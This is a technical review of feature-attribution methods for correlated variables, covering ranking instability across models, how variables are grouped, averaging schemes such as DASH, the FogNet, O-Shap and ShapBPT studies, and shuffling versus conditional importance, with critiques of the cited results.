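Correlated variables are often not interchangeable. In data on 32,581 Lending Club loans, Caraker and colleagues found a correlation of 0.86 between an applicant's age and the length of their credit history, but their order was stable because age contributed about three times as much. How large the difference must be to keep the order stable is less clear. In one of their simulations at a correlation of 0.9, reversals stopped once the true coefficients differed by 0.2 (1.1 and 0.9). In another at the same correlation,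 the reversal rate was still 40 percent when the coefficients differed by 0.5.

Faithfulness matters for explaining one model, and stability for explaining a class of models. If a lender's model refuses an applicant, the reason lies in that model, and what another seed would have produced is irrelevant. A biologist choosing genes to study needs stability instead, since the quirks of one model are of no interest. An applicant may need a ranking that is both faithful and stable, to explain this refusal and give some idea of what would matter to next year's model.

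Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applications with five income variables correlated at 0.7, and trained 25 models. For 43 percent of the 6,602 refused applicants, the top reason for refusal depended on the model. They treat this as evidence that stated reasons are unreliable, but each reason could be correct for the model that produced it. The result is better read as a warning against treating one model's reason as a lasting fact about the applicant.

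### The predicted ratio for gradient boosting

The theorem doesn't quantify how unevenly one model divides credit between correlated variables. For gradient boosting, Caraker and colleagues predict that the variable the first tree splits on gets $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times as much credit as any other variable in its group.

The derivation starts with a first tree that splits on $j$. The part of $k$ that $j$ can't predict has variance $1-\rho^2$. Caraker and colleagues assume that later trees split on $j$ and $k$ in proportion to their signal strengths, which they take to be 1 for $j$ and $1-\rho^2$ for $k$. If a variable's importance is proportional to its number of splits, the ratio follows.

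They tested this on simulated data with ten variables in two groups of five, and counted the splits in models of 100 trees. Depth is the number of successive splits a tree can make.

| Correlation | Predicted ratio | Depth 1 | Depth 3 | Depth 6 | Depth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.10 | 1.28 | 1.19 | 1.65 | 2.23 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.32 | 1.26 | 1.67 | 2.25 |
| 0.7 | 1.96 | 1.42 | 1.24 | 1.74 | 2.28 |
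| 0.9 | 5.26 | 1.99 | 1.30 | 1.90 | 2.49 |
| 0.95 | 10.26 | 2.16 | 1.32 | 2.03 | 2.62 |

At a correlation of 0.9, the predicted ratio is 5.26, but the measured ratios range from 1.30 to 2.49. The predicted ratio also rises too steeply, growing ninefold between the lowest and highest correlations while the measured ratio at depth 3 grows by 11 percent.

One likely reason is that the derivation discounts $k$ for what $j$ has explained but never discounts $j$ for what earlier trees have extracted from it. Caraker and colleagues offer a different correction. A single split divides cases into only two sets, so it captures at most $2/\pi$, or 64 percent, of the variance of a normal variable. Replacing $\rho^2$ with $0.64\rho^2$ gives 2.06 at a correlation of 0.9, close to the 1.99 measured at depth 1. For depth 3 they had to fit a different constant, 0.30, and the corrected formula does not fit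 depth 10 at all. They describe their formulas as order-of-magnitude predictions.

The general mechanism has better support. In a companion paper, *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) simulated five equally important variables with a correlation of 0.9. Importance became more concentrated on one of the five as they added trees to a single model, but not when they spread the same number of trees over independently trained models and averaged the results.

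The formula's failure doesn't make rankings more stable. A ratio of 1.3 is enough to put one variable first, and the order reverses if the next model has the same ratio in favor of another variable.

### The survey of 77 datasets

To find out how common reversals are, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 gradient-boosting models with different seeds on each of 77 public datasets. They looked only at pairs of variables with a correlation above 0.5 in absolute value, and counted how many of the 20 models ranked the pair in each order. The reversal rate was the smaller count divided by 20. They called a dataset unstable if at least one such pair had a rate above 10 percent, meaning that at least three models ranked the pair in the opposite order from the rest. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68 percent) were unstable.

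The survey counted a dataset as unstable if it had even one unstable pair of variables, including a pair near the bottom of the ranking. The paper's introduction describes the 68 percent figure as the share of datasets in which the most important variable changed, but the survey didn't measure that. Datasets with more variables have more pairs that could be unstable. The share of unstable datasets was 35 percent among those with fewer than 20 variables and 93 percent among the rest.

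Caraker and colleagues consider 68 percent a lower bound, because 20 models would detect a pair with a true rate of exactly 10 percent only 32 percent of the time. But a false detection becomes more likely as the number of pairs grows. A pair with a true rate of 5 percent has a 7.5 percent chance of crossing the threshold. If a dataset had 20 such pairs and they behaved independently, the chance that at least one would cross it is 79 percent. The survey is good evidence that unstable pairs are common, but not that most rankings change in ways that matter.

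### Gene panels from equally accurate models

The models in the survey differed only by seed. In *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, Bensmail (2026) instead varied a setting that analysts choose, the strength of the penalty on large weights in logistic regression. The task was to distinguish tumors from normal tissue by the activity of 1,000 genes. Bensmail split the patients into training and test sets in 100 ways and, for each split, fitted one model at each of 100 penalty strengths, giving 10,000 models in total.

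The average accuracy was 98.4 percent, and strongly and weakly penalized models differed by only 0.21 percentage points, but different genes ranked highest in the two groups. The gene HMGCS2 was among the top 50 for strongly penalized models in 73 of the 100 divisions, and never for weakly penalized ones. The gene CCK was among the top 50 in 2 divisions for strongly penalized models and in 87 for weakly penalized ones.

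Retraining with new seeds would not have revealed this. For a given dataset and penalty, this kind of logistic regression has a single best solution, so every seed gives essentially the same model. Bensmail also trained boosted trees on the same data, changing only the seed, and their SHAP attributions were almost identical in direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.98. A ranking can therefore be stable across seeds and still depend on a setting that nobody varied.

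Changing the training data can have an even larger effect. Bensmail reconstructed a published procedure for predicting resistance to radiation from the gene activity of 915 tumors, and refitted it on 20 resamples of the patients. On average, two refits shared about nine of their top 50 genes. The difference came from the models rather than from the patients used to compute the attributions. The overlap between gene lists (shared genes as a fraction of all genes on either list) was 0.89 when Bensmail explained one model on two separate sets of 40 patients, but 0.11 when two models were explained on the same 40 patients.

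Correlation among genes is a plausible cause, but Bensmail does not claim to have established it. Duplicating an informative variable in artificial data produced several different explanations. Replacing the real genes with fewer, uncorrelated combinations of them left only one explanation, but also discarded much of the data.

### Retraining, testing and averaging

Caraker and colleagues propose a procedure for finding out which parts of a ranking to trust. With the lessons of the gene study added, it goes as follows:

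1. Train several models that are about equally accurate. Vary the seed, and also the training sample and any settings that another competent analyst might have chosen differently.
2. Compute each variable's average absolute attribution in each model, using the same cases throughout.
3. For each pair of correlated variables, take the difference between their scores in each of the $M$ models. Calculate
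$$Z = \frac{|\text{mean difference}|}{\text{standard deviation of the differences}/\sqrt{M}}$$
4. Average the scores over the models and rank the variables by the averages. If $Z$ is below 1.96 for a pair, report a tie.

They suggest five models for the test and at least 25 for the average. With only five models and a threshold of 1.96, about 12 percent of truly tied pairs would be counted as settled, even if the differences are normally distributed. The usual small-sample correction raises the threshold to 2.78.

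For the two tumor measurements, the average scores were 0.940 for perimeter and 0.901 for area. The gap is about 0.15 times its standard deviation across models, so 25 models would typically give $Z = 0.15 \times \sqrt{25} = 0.75$, which is a tie. By the paper's formula, the average would need about 120 models to show the right order 95 percent of the time. In the paper's experiments, reversals between averages fell to 30 percent with 25 models and to zero with 50. But there were only 50 models to draw on, so every average of 50 used the same models and no reversal was possible.

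A high $Z$ means that the order of the *averages* is settled, but the next model may still show a different order. By the formula of Caraker and colleagues, the chance that a single model reverses the average order is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $-Z/\sqrt{M}$, where $M$ is the number of models. At the threshold of $Z = 1.96$, this is 19 percent with five models and 35 percent with 25, not the roughly 2.5 percent they state. With 25 models, $Z$ would have to be 9.8 to bring the rate down to 2.5 percent. The share of models that reverse each pair is therefore worth reporting alongside $Z$.

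The averaging step is the core of DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP). The full version trains 200 boosted models with varied settings and restricts each tree to some of the variables. It then discards the less accurate models, selects up to 30 that rely on different variables, and averages their SHAP values.

Caraker and colleagues measured stability with a score that is 1 when repeated runs give the same ranking. On simulated data with a correlation of 0.9, DASH scored 0.977, the best single model 0.958, and one large model with as many trees as the whole collection 0.938. Averaging over seeds did as well as DASH. The differences were larger on the tumor data, where the best single model scored 0.376, averaging over seeds 0.862, and DASH 0.925.

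### What averaging gives up

An average describes a collection of models and may not match any of them. In the radiation study, no refit's top 50 genes included more than 23 of the 50 on the averaged list. Someone who wants to explain or debug a deployed model should therefore use that model's own attributions and report the instability next to them.

The average also depends on which models go into it. Bensmail simulated analysts who each averaged attributions over a range of penalties and reported the top 50 genes. HMGCS2 appeared in none of 50 reports when the range was conventional, but in more than 80 percent when it was centered on strong penalties. The models' average accuracy barely changes with the range, so an analyst can't tell from accuracy that a gene has dropped out. Bensmail recommends reporting the range, along with how much of the list any single model contains.

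Bensmail's analysts averaged signed attributions, which can cancel if a gene counts towards tumor in one model and against it in another. Averaging absolute values avoids this but hides the difference in direction.

Averaging over many models cannot reliably rank two interchangeable variables. An average over 1,000 models will still put one slightly ahead, and an average over another 1,000 is as likely to reverse that order as to repeat it. The test is therefore needed to identify the tie. Declaring a tie discards the order that each model had, which for five interchangeable variables is one of 120 possible orders. Caraker and colleagues argue that this loses little of value, because retraining would have changed the order anyway.

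Other summaries keep more of the disagreement between models. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* lists several, including the range and the full distribution of a variable's importance across a Rashomon set. Another option is to report only the orderings that hold across the set, which leaves some pairs of variables unranked.

Reversals are much rarer between groups than within them. In simulated data with four groups of five variables and a correlation of 0.9 within each group, Caraker and colleagues found reversals in 48 percent of comparisons within a group and fewer than 2 percent of comparisons between groups. They recommend reporting a total for each correlated group and describing its members as interchangeable if their order is unsettled. The total should come from adding the members' signed contributions in each case before taking the absolute value, because adding their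 absolute scores would overstate a group whose contributions cancel.

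## Choosing the groups

Reporting one total for each correlated group requires deciding which variables belong together. For two tumor measurements with a correlation of 0.98, that is easy. Most cases are less clear, and the choice can determine which group ranks first. Analysts form groups in five main ways:

| Basis for the groups | Captures | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Subject knowledge | Variables that measure one thing or come from the same calculation | Dependence and interaction that nobody expected |
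| Correlation | Variables that rise and fall together | Curved relations, and interaction between uncorrelated variables |
| Mutual information | Any dependence between two variables | Interaction between independent variables |
| Neighborhood in space or time | Adjacent pixels, sensors or time steps, which tend to be similar | Relations between distant places or times |
| Causal or process graph | Variables that act through one mechanism, even if they are uncorrelated | Relations the model learned that are not in the graph |

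### Subject knowledge and process graphs

One reason to group variables is that the same facts can often be recorded in several ways. *Why Groups Matter* (Chen, Chen and Ye, 2024) gives the example of a lender who counts late payments. The lender can keep separate counts of payments less than three months late and payments more than three months late, or keep the total number of late payments and the number more than three months late.

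In their example, an applicant has 40 payments more than three months late and none less than three months late. A third variable is also high enough to raise the estimated probability of default from almost 0 to almost 1 by itself. With the first pair of counts, only one late-payment count can do the same, so that count and the third variable each get a Shapley value of ½. With the second pair, both counts equal 40 and each of the three variables can raise the probability alone, so each gets ⅓ and the late payments' combined share rises to ⅔. If the two counts are treated as a single player, their share is ½ with either pair.

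The shift comes from the probability scale. This model is a plain sum in log-odds, and the late payments contribute 80 with either pair of counts. But the same inconsistency can appear in log-odds if late payments interact with a variable outside their group.

Chen, Chen and Ye recommend grouping variables that describe the same characteristic in the same unit if there is more than one reasonable way to record them. They also recommend grouping a ratio with the quantities used to calculate it, so utilization belongs with balance and limit.

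Groups based on subject knowledge can still separate variables that interact, such as file age and utilization in the loan simulation by Sudjianto and Burakov.

A diagram of the process behind the data can reveal such links. In laser processing, power divided by scan speed gives the energy delivered per unit of length. If an experimenter varies power and speed independently, they are uncorrelated, but they still belong in the same group if the outcome depends on that energy. Similarly, breakfast belongs with blood glucose in the diabetes example, because the amount eaten changes what a given reading means. However, the diagram describes the process rather than the classifier, which may rely on something else, such as a quirk in how one hospital recorded its patients.

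### Correlation and mutual information

Clustering variables by correlation requires data but no expertise. It usually makes sense to measure the correlations within each class, because differences between the classes also make variables correlated.

In the suppressor example, $x_1$ and $x_3$ are independent within each class, so their evidence adds up. But both tend to be high in one class and low in the other, so their correlation is 0.5 when the classes are pooled. The pooled correlation between $x_1$ and the suppressor $x_2$ is only slightly higher, at 0.57, although those two have to be interpreted together. Within each class, $x_1$ has a correlation of 0 with $x_3$ and 0.8 with $x_2$, so the within-class correlations give the right grouping, with $x_1$ and $x_2$ together and $x_3$ separate.

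Correlation can also miss curved relations. If $x$ is distributed symmetrically around zero, its correlation with $x^2$ is zero, even though $x$ determines $x^2$. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and it is zero only if the two are independent. *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations* (Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues, 2021) clusters variables with a regularized version of it, the maximal information coefficient. The aim is to form groups that are nearly independent of each other, because marginal and conditional replacement then give nearly the same group attributions.

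Neither measure would group the two fair coin flips that matter only in combination, because the flips are independent of each other. Finding that pair requires looking at the outcome or the model as well as the inputs.

### From a cluster tree to groups

Suppose five credit variables have these correlations, ignoring sign:

| | Utilization | Late payments | Longest delay | File age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
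| Balance | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Utilization | | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Late payments | | | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Longest delay | | | | 0.1 |

Hierarchical clustering starts with each variable in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters. Let the distance between two variables be 1 minus their correlation, and the distance between two clusters be the average over all pairs with one variable in each. The merges are then:

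1. Balance and utilization merge at a height of 0.2.
2. Late payments and longest delay merge at 0.3.
3. These two pairs merge at 0.6, because the four correlations between them average 0.4.
4. File age joins the other four at 0.875.

Cutting the tree at a height of 0.5 undoes every merge above that height and leaves three groups: balance with utilization, late payments with longest delay, and file age alone. Cutting at 0.7 leaves two groups, file age and the other four variables. The merges below the cut form sub-groups, so the four-variable group divides into a credit-use pair and a delinquency pair. Miroshnikov and colleagues also use such nested groupings, indexed by a number between 0 and 1 that can represent the strength of dependence.

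The cut height can change the ranking. Suppose that file age contributes +0.8 to one applicant's log-odds, balance +0.4, utilization +0.5, and the two delinquency variables +0.3 each. File age ranks first among the single variables. With the cut at 0.5, balance and utilization form a group that ranks first with a total of +0.9. With the cut at 0.7, the group also includes the two delinquency variables and totals +1.5, almost twice as much as file age.

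A common rule is to cut the tree in the widest gap between merges. Here, the gap from 0.3 to 0.6 is 0.3 wide and the gap from 0.6 to 0.875 is 0.275 wide, so the rule barely favors three groups over two. The number of groups can also depend on the definition of distance between clusters. The two pairs merge at 0.5 if it is the distance between their closest members and at 0.7 if it is the distance between their farthest members, so a cut at 0.65 would give two groups under the first definition and three under the second.

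### A fog classifier explained at three scales

*Aggregation strategies to improve XAI for geoscience models that use correlated, high-dimensional rasters* (Krell, Kamangir and colleagues, 2023) tests how much the grouping matters for a real classifier, FogNet. This neural network predicts, 24 hours ahead, whether visibility at an airport in Port Aransas, Texas, will fall below 6,400 meters. Its input has 384 channels, each a 32 × 32-cell map of one quantity, such as temperature, typically at one altitude and one time.

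The designers of FogNet had arranged the channels in five groups based on physics:

- wind
- turbulence and specific humidity
- the temperature profile, meaning temperature and relative humidity at a range of altitudes
- surface moisture, together with related quantities such as vertical air movement
- sea temperature, including its difference from the air temperature

Krell and colleagues explained the network with three groupings: these five groups, the 384 individual channels, and small patches within each channel. They calculated permutation importance for each grouping on 2,229 test cases, using scores of forecasting skill rather than plain accuracy because about 96 percent of cases had no fog. They added up the importance scores for patches and channels within each of the five groups to compare the three groupings directly.

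For the five groups, the study also used two methods that require more computation. One was to retrain the network, leaving out one group at a time. The other, LossSHAP, averages a group's effect on performance over all combinations of the other groups being present or absent. Training took more than two hours, so retraining once for each of the 393,216 input values would have taken about 90 years.

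Different groupings led to opposite conclusions. Adding up the scores for patches or channels ranked the surface-moisture group as the most important of the five, but shuffling whole groups ranked it as the least important. Shuffling patches gave the temperature profile almost no importance, although it was clearly important as a whole.

Krell and colleagues argue that each grouping tests something different, so these results need not contradict each other. Shuffling a patch tests whether the model depends on that patch by itself. Shuffling a group tests whether the model depends on anything in the group, including patterns that span many channels. Fog often forms under a temperature inversion, in which the air gets warmer with height. A map of temperature at one altitude can't show an inversion, so Krell and colleagues take the importance of the whole profile as evidence that FogNet learned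 the vertical pattern.

The intermediate grouping supports their interpretation, because the importance of wind, turbulence and the temperature profile fell as the units became smaller, from groups to channels to patches. If they had compared only two groupings, chance or an inaccurate method would have been a more plausible explanation for the difference.

But the scores don't establish that FogNet detects inversions, because redundancy could produce the same result. If the network averaged many similar temperature maps, shuffling one of them would hardly change the average, while shuffling all of them would change it a lot. If it compared only two altitudes, shuffling either one would do serious damage, so those two channels would score high individually. The results therefore suggest that FogNet uses many channels of the profile, but they don't show what it calculates from them. Adding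 the same number of degrees to every temperature channel could tell us more, because it changes the average but leaves an inversion intact.

The ranking of the five groups was also uncertain. Permutation importance and LossSHAP ranked them differently, and retraining gave all five similar scores, probably because a retrained network can compensate for a missing group. At the finest scale, Krell and colleagues repeated the shuffling three times, and each run took 80 hours. The resulting maps of important patches had little in common, although the channel totals gave fairly consistent rankings.

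They also calculated attributions for individual forecasts. Over the whole test set, the SHAP values of the five groups looked similar. But when FogNet predicted fog, surface moisture contributed the most. For patches, they analyzed 293 forecasts using PartitionSHAP, which calculates Owen values over a tree of nested regions. The sea-temperature channels had a strong influence both when FogNet correctly predicted fog that drifted in from the sea and when it missed such fog. Influence that helps some forecasts and harms others partly cancels out in a performance score, which may explain why sea temperature had less importance than surface moisture.

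The five groups are coupled with one another. An inversion suppresses turbulence and affects the wind near the surface, so shuffling only the temperature profile can create weather that could not occur. Nobody knows the correct attribution for FogNet, so Krell and colleagues could not check which explanation was most accurate.

### Partitions of an image

The standard version of PartitionSHAP builds its tree by repeatedly cutting the image in half, regardless of where the objects are. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) discusses the strengths and limits of several alternatives. A coarse grid suits diffuse patterns, while a fine grid suits local ones but can give noisier scores. Superpixels, which are clusters of neighboring pixels with similar colors, follow visible edges but depend on the clustering algorithm. For brain scans, an atlas provides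 easily interpreted anatomical regions, but their borders may not match the patterns in the data.

In *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026) propose a consistency condition for nested regions. If a classifier assigns a region to a category, it must also assign every region that contains it to that category. For example, if a dog's face is enough for the label "dog", a larger region around the face should also be enough. A grid can violate this condition because a larger rectangle may add background that weakens the signal. Zhou and colleagues say that standard superpixels also fail the condition.

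The O-Shap method first outlines small regions with an edge detector, then merges neighboring regions that get similar scores from the classifier when the rest of the image is masked.

Zhou and colleagues' proof that O-Shap satisfies the condition assumes that a merged region's score is the average of its parts' scores. This rules out interaction between the parts, which is one of the main reasons to form groups. The proof also assumes that merged regions have similar scores, but merging continues until one region covers the whole image, so the dog must eventually merge with the background. The condition itself is also debatable, because a classifier's output may really change when more of the scene is visible, and a hierarchy that reveals this is not necessarily bad.

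The measured results for O-Shap and ordinary SHAP are mixed. On photographs from 50 categories, Zhou and colleagues compared the highlighted areas with the true outlines of the objects, dividing the area the two shared by the total area they covered. O-Shap averaged 0.34 and SHAP 0.28. On a test that used rectangular boxes around the objects, O-Shap scored 0.47 and SHAP 0.61. Neither test isolates the benefit of the new hierarchy, because the paper compares it directly with grid and superpixel trees only through heat maps for a few images.

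Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, build a tree of regions without using the classifier's scores. They start with single pixels and repeatedly merge the two adjacent regions with the smallest value of

$$(\text{color range})^2 \times \text{area} \times \sqrt{\text{perimeter}},$$

where all three quantities describe the merged region. This favors regions with uniform color and compact shape, and the area term keeps the tree balanced. The method then calculates Owen values from the top of the tree down. It splits the regions with the largest contributions first and stops when it has used up a fixed number of model evaluations.

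The most informative of the seven ShapBPT experiments used an artificial model whose output was the fraction of an object's pixels left visible, so the correct attribution was known to be equal credit for every pixel of the object and none for the background. On 574 images, ShapBPT scored better than a grid tree when both used 100, 500 or 1,000 evaluations.

ShapBPT also did better than grids on most measures with real classifiers. One exception was that, on a standard image network, the grid was slightly better at finding the pixels that restore the model's output when added to a blank image. Some of the other measures score overlap with the object's outline, which favors a tree that follows visible edges even if the classifier relies partly on the background.

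Color is the most important term in the merging rule. On 100 images, removing the color term reduced the best overlap with the object by 24 percent, compared with 4 percent for the perimeter term.

Rashid and colleagues also asked 20 graduate students to rank explanations from four methods for each of four images. ShapBPT came first in 51 percent of the 80 rankings and the grid tree in 6 percent. Only ShapBPT's lead over the grid tree was statistically significant at the 5 percent level. The students liked ShapBPT's crisp outlines, but an outline can look convincing whether or not the classifier used it.

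### Natural and random hierarchies

*Multi-Resolution Attribution from Adaptive Routing State* (Armstrong, 2026) measured what happens when a hierarchy is arbitrary. The experiment divides credit among language models rather than input variables. A routing system sends each of 880 coding problems to one of 18 models by choosing a branch at each level of a three-level tree. It adjusts the branch weights according to whether the chosen model solves the problem. A model's credit is the product of the weights along its path. For example, if a branch with a weight of 0.6 splits 70 to 30 between two models, they get 0.42 and 0.18.

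Armstrong first grouped models of similar quality, and the ranking by credit agreed fairly well with the ranking by share of problems solved (average Kendall's tau of 0.74). With ten random groupings of the same models, the average fell to 0.51. The spread in credit among the three top-level groups also halved, from 0.28 to 0.14, as expected when each group mixes strong and weak models.

The natural hierarchy had an advantage because Armstrong built it from results on the same problems. But in a check on a subset of the models, a hierarchy based on a general-knowledge test did about as well as one based on the coding problems, with averages of 0.66 and 0.64. A hierarchy that suits one task can be poor for another. On a different set of coding problems, the original grouping gave a tau of only 0.11. Regrouping the models by their results on that set raised it to 0.48.

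The tree guides the routing in this system, so regrouping the models changes what the system learns, while regrouping the inputs of a trained classifier changes only the explanation. The experiment is therefore more relevant to classifiers with built-in groups than to post-hoc explanations.

### Checking a grouping

It is best to fix the groups before calculating any attributions. In the credit example, changing the cut height alone could rank file age, the credit-use pair or the four-variable group first, so an analyst who has already seen the contributions can choose which one ranks first. A written record of the grouping should include the measure of dependence, the definition of distance between clusters and the cut height.

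*A Super-pixel-based Approach to the Stable Interpretation of Neural Networks* (2024) forms groups in images from the pixels alone, which is one way to keep the groups separate from the results. O-Shap lacks this protection because it merges regions using the classifier's scores. The same concern applies to networks that learn their groups during training.

The next step is to check for coupling between groups. For dependence, this means listing the strongest correlations or mutual information between variables in different groups. In the credit example, the cut at 0.5 puts utilization and late payments in different groups even though their correlation is 0.5.

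To measure the interaction between two groups, the analyst changes each group separately, then both together, and compares the effects on the log-odds. In the loan simulation, one near-passer had a young file and unused credit lines. Under the true risk formula, switching from this near-passer's file age and utilization to the refused applicant's changes the log-odds by 1.80 more when both are switched together than the sum of the two separate changes. When an interaction is this large, the analyst should either merge the two groups or report the interaction next to their totals.

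The last check is to regroup the variables and compare the results, using a coarser grouping, a finer one and at least one formed on a different basis. If the same variables rank highest under every grouping, the conclusion doesn't depend on the grouping. If the ranking changes with the scale, as it did for FogNet, the report should give the results at each scale.

A large group can rank first simply because it has more members. When image regions differ widely in size, *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* suggests comparing their average attribution per pixel. For other variables, a group can be compared with random groups of the same size. If a group of five variables gets no more attribution than five variables picked at random, its high rank may reflect only its size.

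## Measuring a group's importance across a dataset

An analyst can measure how much a group of variables matters to a classifier by removing the group and seeing how much worse the predictions get across a dataset. Because a trained classifier needs a value for every input, the analyst has to either replace the group's values or train a new classifier without the group. When variables are correlated, this choice can change the group's importance score tenfold.

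### Shuffling, redrawing and refitting

Let $f$ be the model, $L$ the measure of error, $X_G$ the variables in group $G$ (which can be a single variable), and $X_{-G}$ all the others. The group's importance is the average error without it minus the average error with it, $\mathbb{E}[L(f(X), Y)]$. There are three common ways to get the error without the group:

| Method | Error without the group | Question it answers |
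|---|---|---|
| Shuffling (marginal replacement) | $\mathbb{E}[L(f(\tilde X_G, X_{-G}), Y)]$, with $\tilde X_G$ drawn without regard to $X_{-G}$ | How much does this model rely on the group? |
| Redrawing (conditional replacement) | The same, with $\tilde X_G$ drawn from the values that fit $X_{-G}$ | How much does this model rely on information that only the group supplies? |
| Refitting (leave-one-out importance) | $\mathbb{E}[L(f_{-G}(X_{-G}), Y)]$, where $f_{-G}$ is a new model trained without the group | How much accuracy would we lose by not collecting the group? |

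Shuffling gives each case the group's values from another case chosen at random. The group's values move together, which preserves their correlations with one another but breaks those with everything else. Redrawing requires a second model that predicts the group from the other variables. Refitting requires no replacement values, but it measures what a new model could do, which may differ from what the current one does.

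For a classifier, $L$ is usually the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gave to the true class. The arithmetic is simpler with a numerical outcome and squared error, so suppose $y = x_1 + x_2$ plus noise. Both variables have variance 1, their correlation is 0.9, and the model has learned the correct formula.

- **Shuffling $x_1$** replaces it with an unrelated value $x_1'$. The prediction changes by $x_1' - x_1$, which has variance 1 + 1, so the squared error rises by 2.00.
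- **Redrawing $x_1$** replaces it with a value that fits $x_2$. Once $x_2$ is known, the variance of $x_1$ is only $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$. The old and new values are two independent draws from this narrower distribution, so the error rises by 2 × 0.19 = 0.38.
- **Refitting without $x_1$** gives a model that uses $0.9x_2$ as its best guess for $x_1$. The error rises by 0.19, the variance of the part it can't guess.

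Redrawing increases the error twice as much as refitting because it substitutes a random value for $x_1$, where the refitted model uses the best guess. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (Du, Roeder and Wasserman, 2026) shows that the two methods measure the same quantity when the error is squared and the model is the best possible one. Its definition of redrawing includes a factor of ½ so that the scores match.

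With log loss, the ratio is only roughly two. In the earlier example of noisy coin flips, the outcome has an 80 percent probability if the flips differ and 20 percent if they match. Refitting without one flip raises the loss by 0.28 bits, and redrawing that flip raises it by 0.60 bits.

### Why single costs do not add up to the group's cost

Here are the costs of removing both $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the numerical example:

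| | $x_1$ alone | $x_2$ alone | Sum | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffling | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 7.60 |
| Redrawing | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.76 | 7.60 |
| Refitting | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 3.80 |

As in the earlier redundancy example, $x_1 + x_2$ has a variance of 3.80, of which 1.80 comes from the correlation. A model refitted with neither variable can only predict the average, so its error rises by 3.80. Shuffling the two variables together raises the error by twice that amount. Redrawing them gives the same result as shuffling here, because there are no other variables that the new values must be consistent with.

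Why the sums fall short depends on the method. Shuffling one variable at a time never moves both contributions in the same direction, so it misses the part of the variance that comes from their correlation. That part is 1.8, and doubling it gives 3.60, the gap between 4.00 and 7.60. With redrawing and refitting, the sums fall short because the variables are redundant, so the remaining one can substitute for the missing one.

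The sum of the variables' individual importances can also overstate the group's importance. If the outcome is $x_1 - x_2$, shuffling either variable still raises the loss by 2.00, but shuffling the pair together raises it by only 0.40, because the two contributions mostly cancel. Interaction can also make the sum too high, even when the variables are uncorrelated. Shuffling either coin flip raises the loss by 0.60 bits, and so does shuffling both, because the prediction is reversed half the time in each case. The only reliable way to measure a group's importance is to remove the whole group at once.

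### Impossible inputs

In the numerical example, $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ by more than 1.5 in fewer than one in a thousand real cases, but in 29 percent of cases after $x_1$ is shuffled. Such cases are almost absent from the training data, so a model's error on them depends on how it extrapolates. Shuffling real variables can create absurd cases. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, mention retired children and people who finished high school before they were born.

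They measured the damage on the Boston Housing data, which has 506 records with 13 variables each. The outcome is the value of owner-occupied homes in thousands of dollars, with a variance of 84. One of their models, a linear regression with a term for every pair of variables, explained about 92 percent of the variance in test data. Yet shuffling the variable for large-lot zoning raised its squared error by about 220, more than two and a half times the error from guessing the average price for every record. When they restricted the replacements to plausible values, the increase fell to 0.72, and the zoning variable went from most important to minor.

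A likely reason is that large terms in the regression offset one another in real records but not after shuffling. SHAP had the same problem because it also evaluates the model on mixed records. For a record with a predicted value of 6.0, it gave the property-tax variable a contribution of 448, and one of the predictions used to calculate that contribution was a home value of minus a million dollars.

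The size of the problem depends on the model. In a neural network trained on the same data, shuffling gave highway access a score about four times its restricted score. A random forest was much less affected, which makes sense because its predictions are averages of training outcomes and can't fall outside their range, though they can still be wrong within it.

The restricted replacement that produced the 0.72 works as follows:

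1. Convert each variable to a normal distribution by matching ranks, so that its median becomes 0 and its extremes go to the tails.
2. Predict the variable of interest from the others, and keep the residual, which is the part that the prediction misses.
3. Shuffle the residuals among the cases and add them back to the predictions.
4. Convert the results to the original scale.

Shuffling residuals without the conversion also helps, but it can produce values outside the variable's range. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that the new cases follow the same distribution as the real ones if the converted variables are jointly normal. This condition can fail even when each variable looks normal, since the variables can still depend on one another in a curved way. Their alternative uses knockoffs, artificial variables built to have the same correlations as the real ones. It reduced the zoning score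 only to 54, so the scores from two methods meant to solve the same problem differed by a factor of 75.

Borgonovo and colleagues also tested the methods on a simulated outcome, a weighted sum of ten variables in which $x_1$ to $x_5$ all have a weight of 1. They took the conditional importance under the true formula as the correct answer. For $x_1$ and $x_2$, it falls from 0.167 when the two are uncorrelated to 0.033 when their correlation is 0.9. Ordinary shuffling left both scores near 0.167 in a linear model and a neural network. Borgonovo and colleagues treat this as a departure from the truth, but shuffling should give exactly 0.167 under the true formula, whatever the correlation. Those two models extrapolated well, and their scores measured unconditional rather than conditional importance. Only the random forest, which gave the pair even higher scores, distorted the result.

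An analyst who wants to keep the speed of shuffling can check whether it makes the model extrapolate. *TRIP* (Foote and Krizanc, 2025) describes a test for random forests. Each tree bases its prediction for a case on the training cases in the same leaf (one of the tree's final subdivisions of the data). The test measures how far a shuffled case lies from those training cases and compares this distance with the one obtained by shuffling a random variable added to the data before training. If shuffling a real variable produces clearly larger distances, the forest is extrapolating.

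In a simulation with two correlated variables and six independent ones, the test gave the correlated pair p-values of about 0.0001, while the independent variables had median p-values above 0.5. The test also detected an uncorrelated pair, the sine and cosine of the same angle. In another simulation, six variables formed two blocks with correlations of 0.75, and two variables were independent. Shuffling ranked the independent variables last of the eight by importance, while conditional replacement ranked them first.

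Foote and Krizanc count the conditional ranking as correct. When all eight variables have equal weights, as in their first simulation, the true formula would give them equal shuffling scores. The shuffling ranking, which put the independent variables last, was therefore wrong, but the conditional ranking is not the only defensible one. The test also weakens as variables are added, because all distances become similar. With 50 to 150 cases, it was already weak at a few hundred variables.

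### When correlated variables score too low

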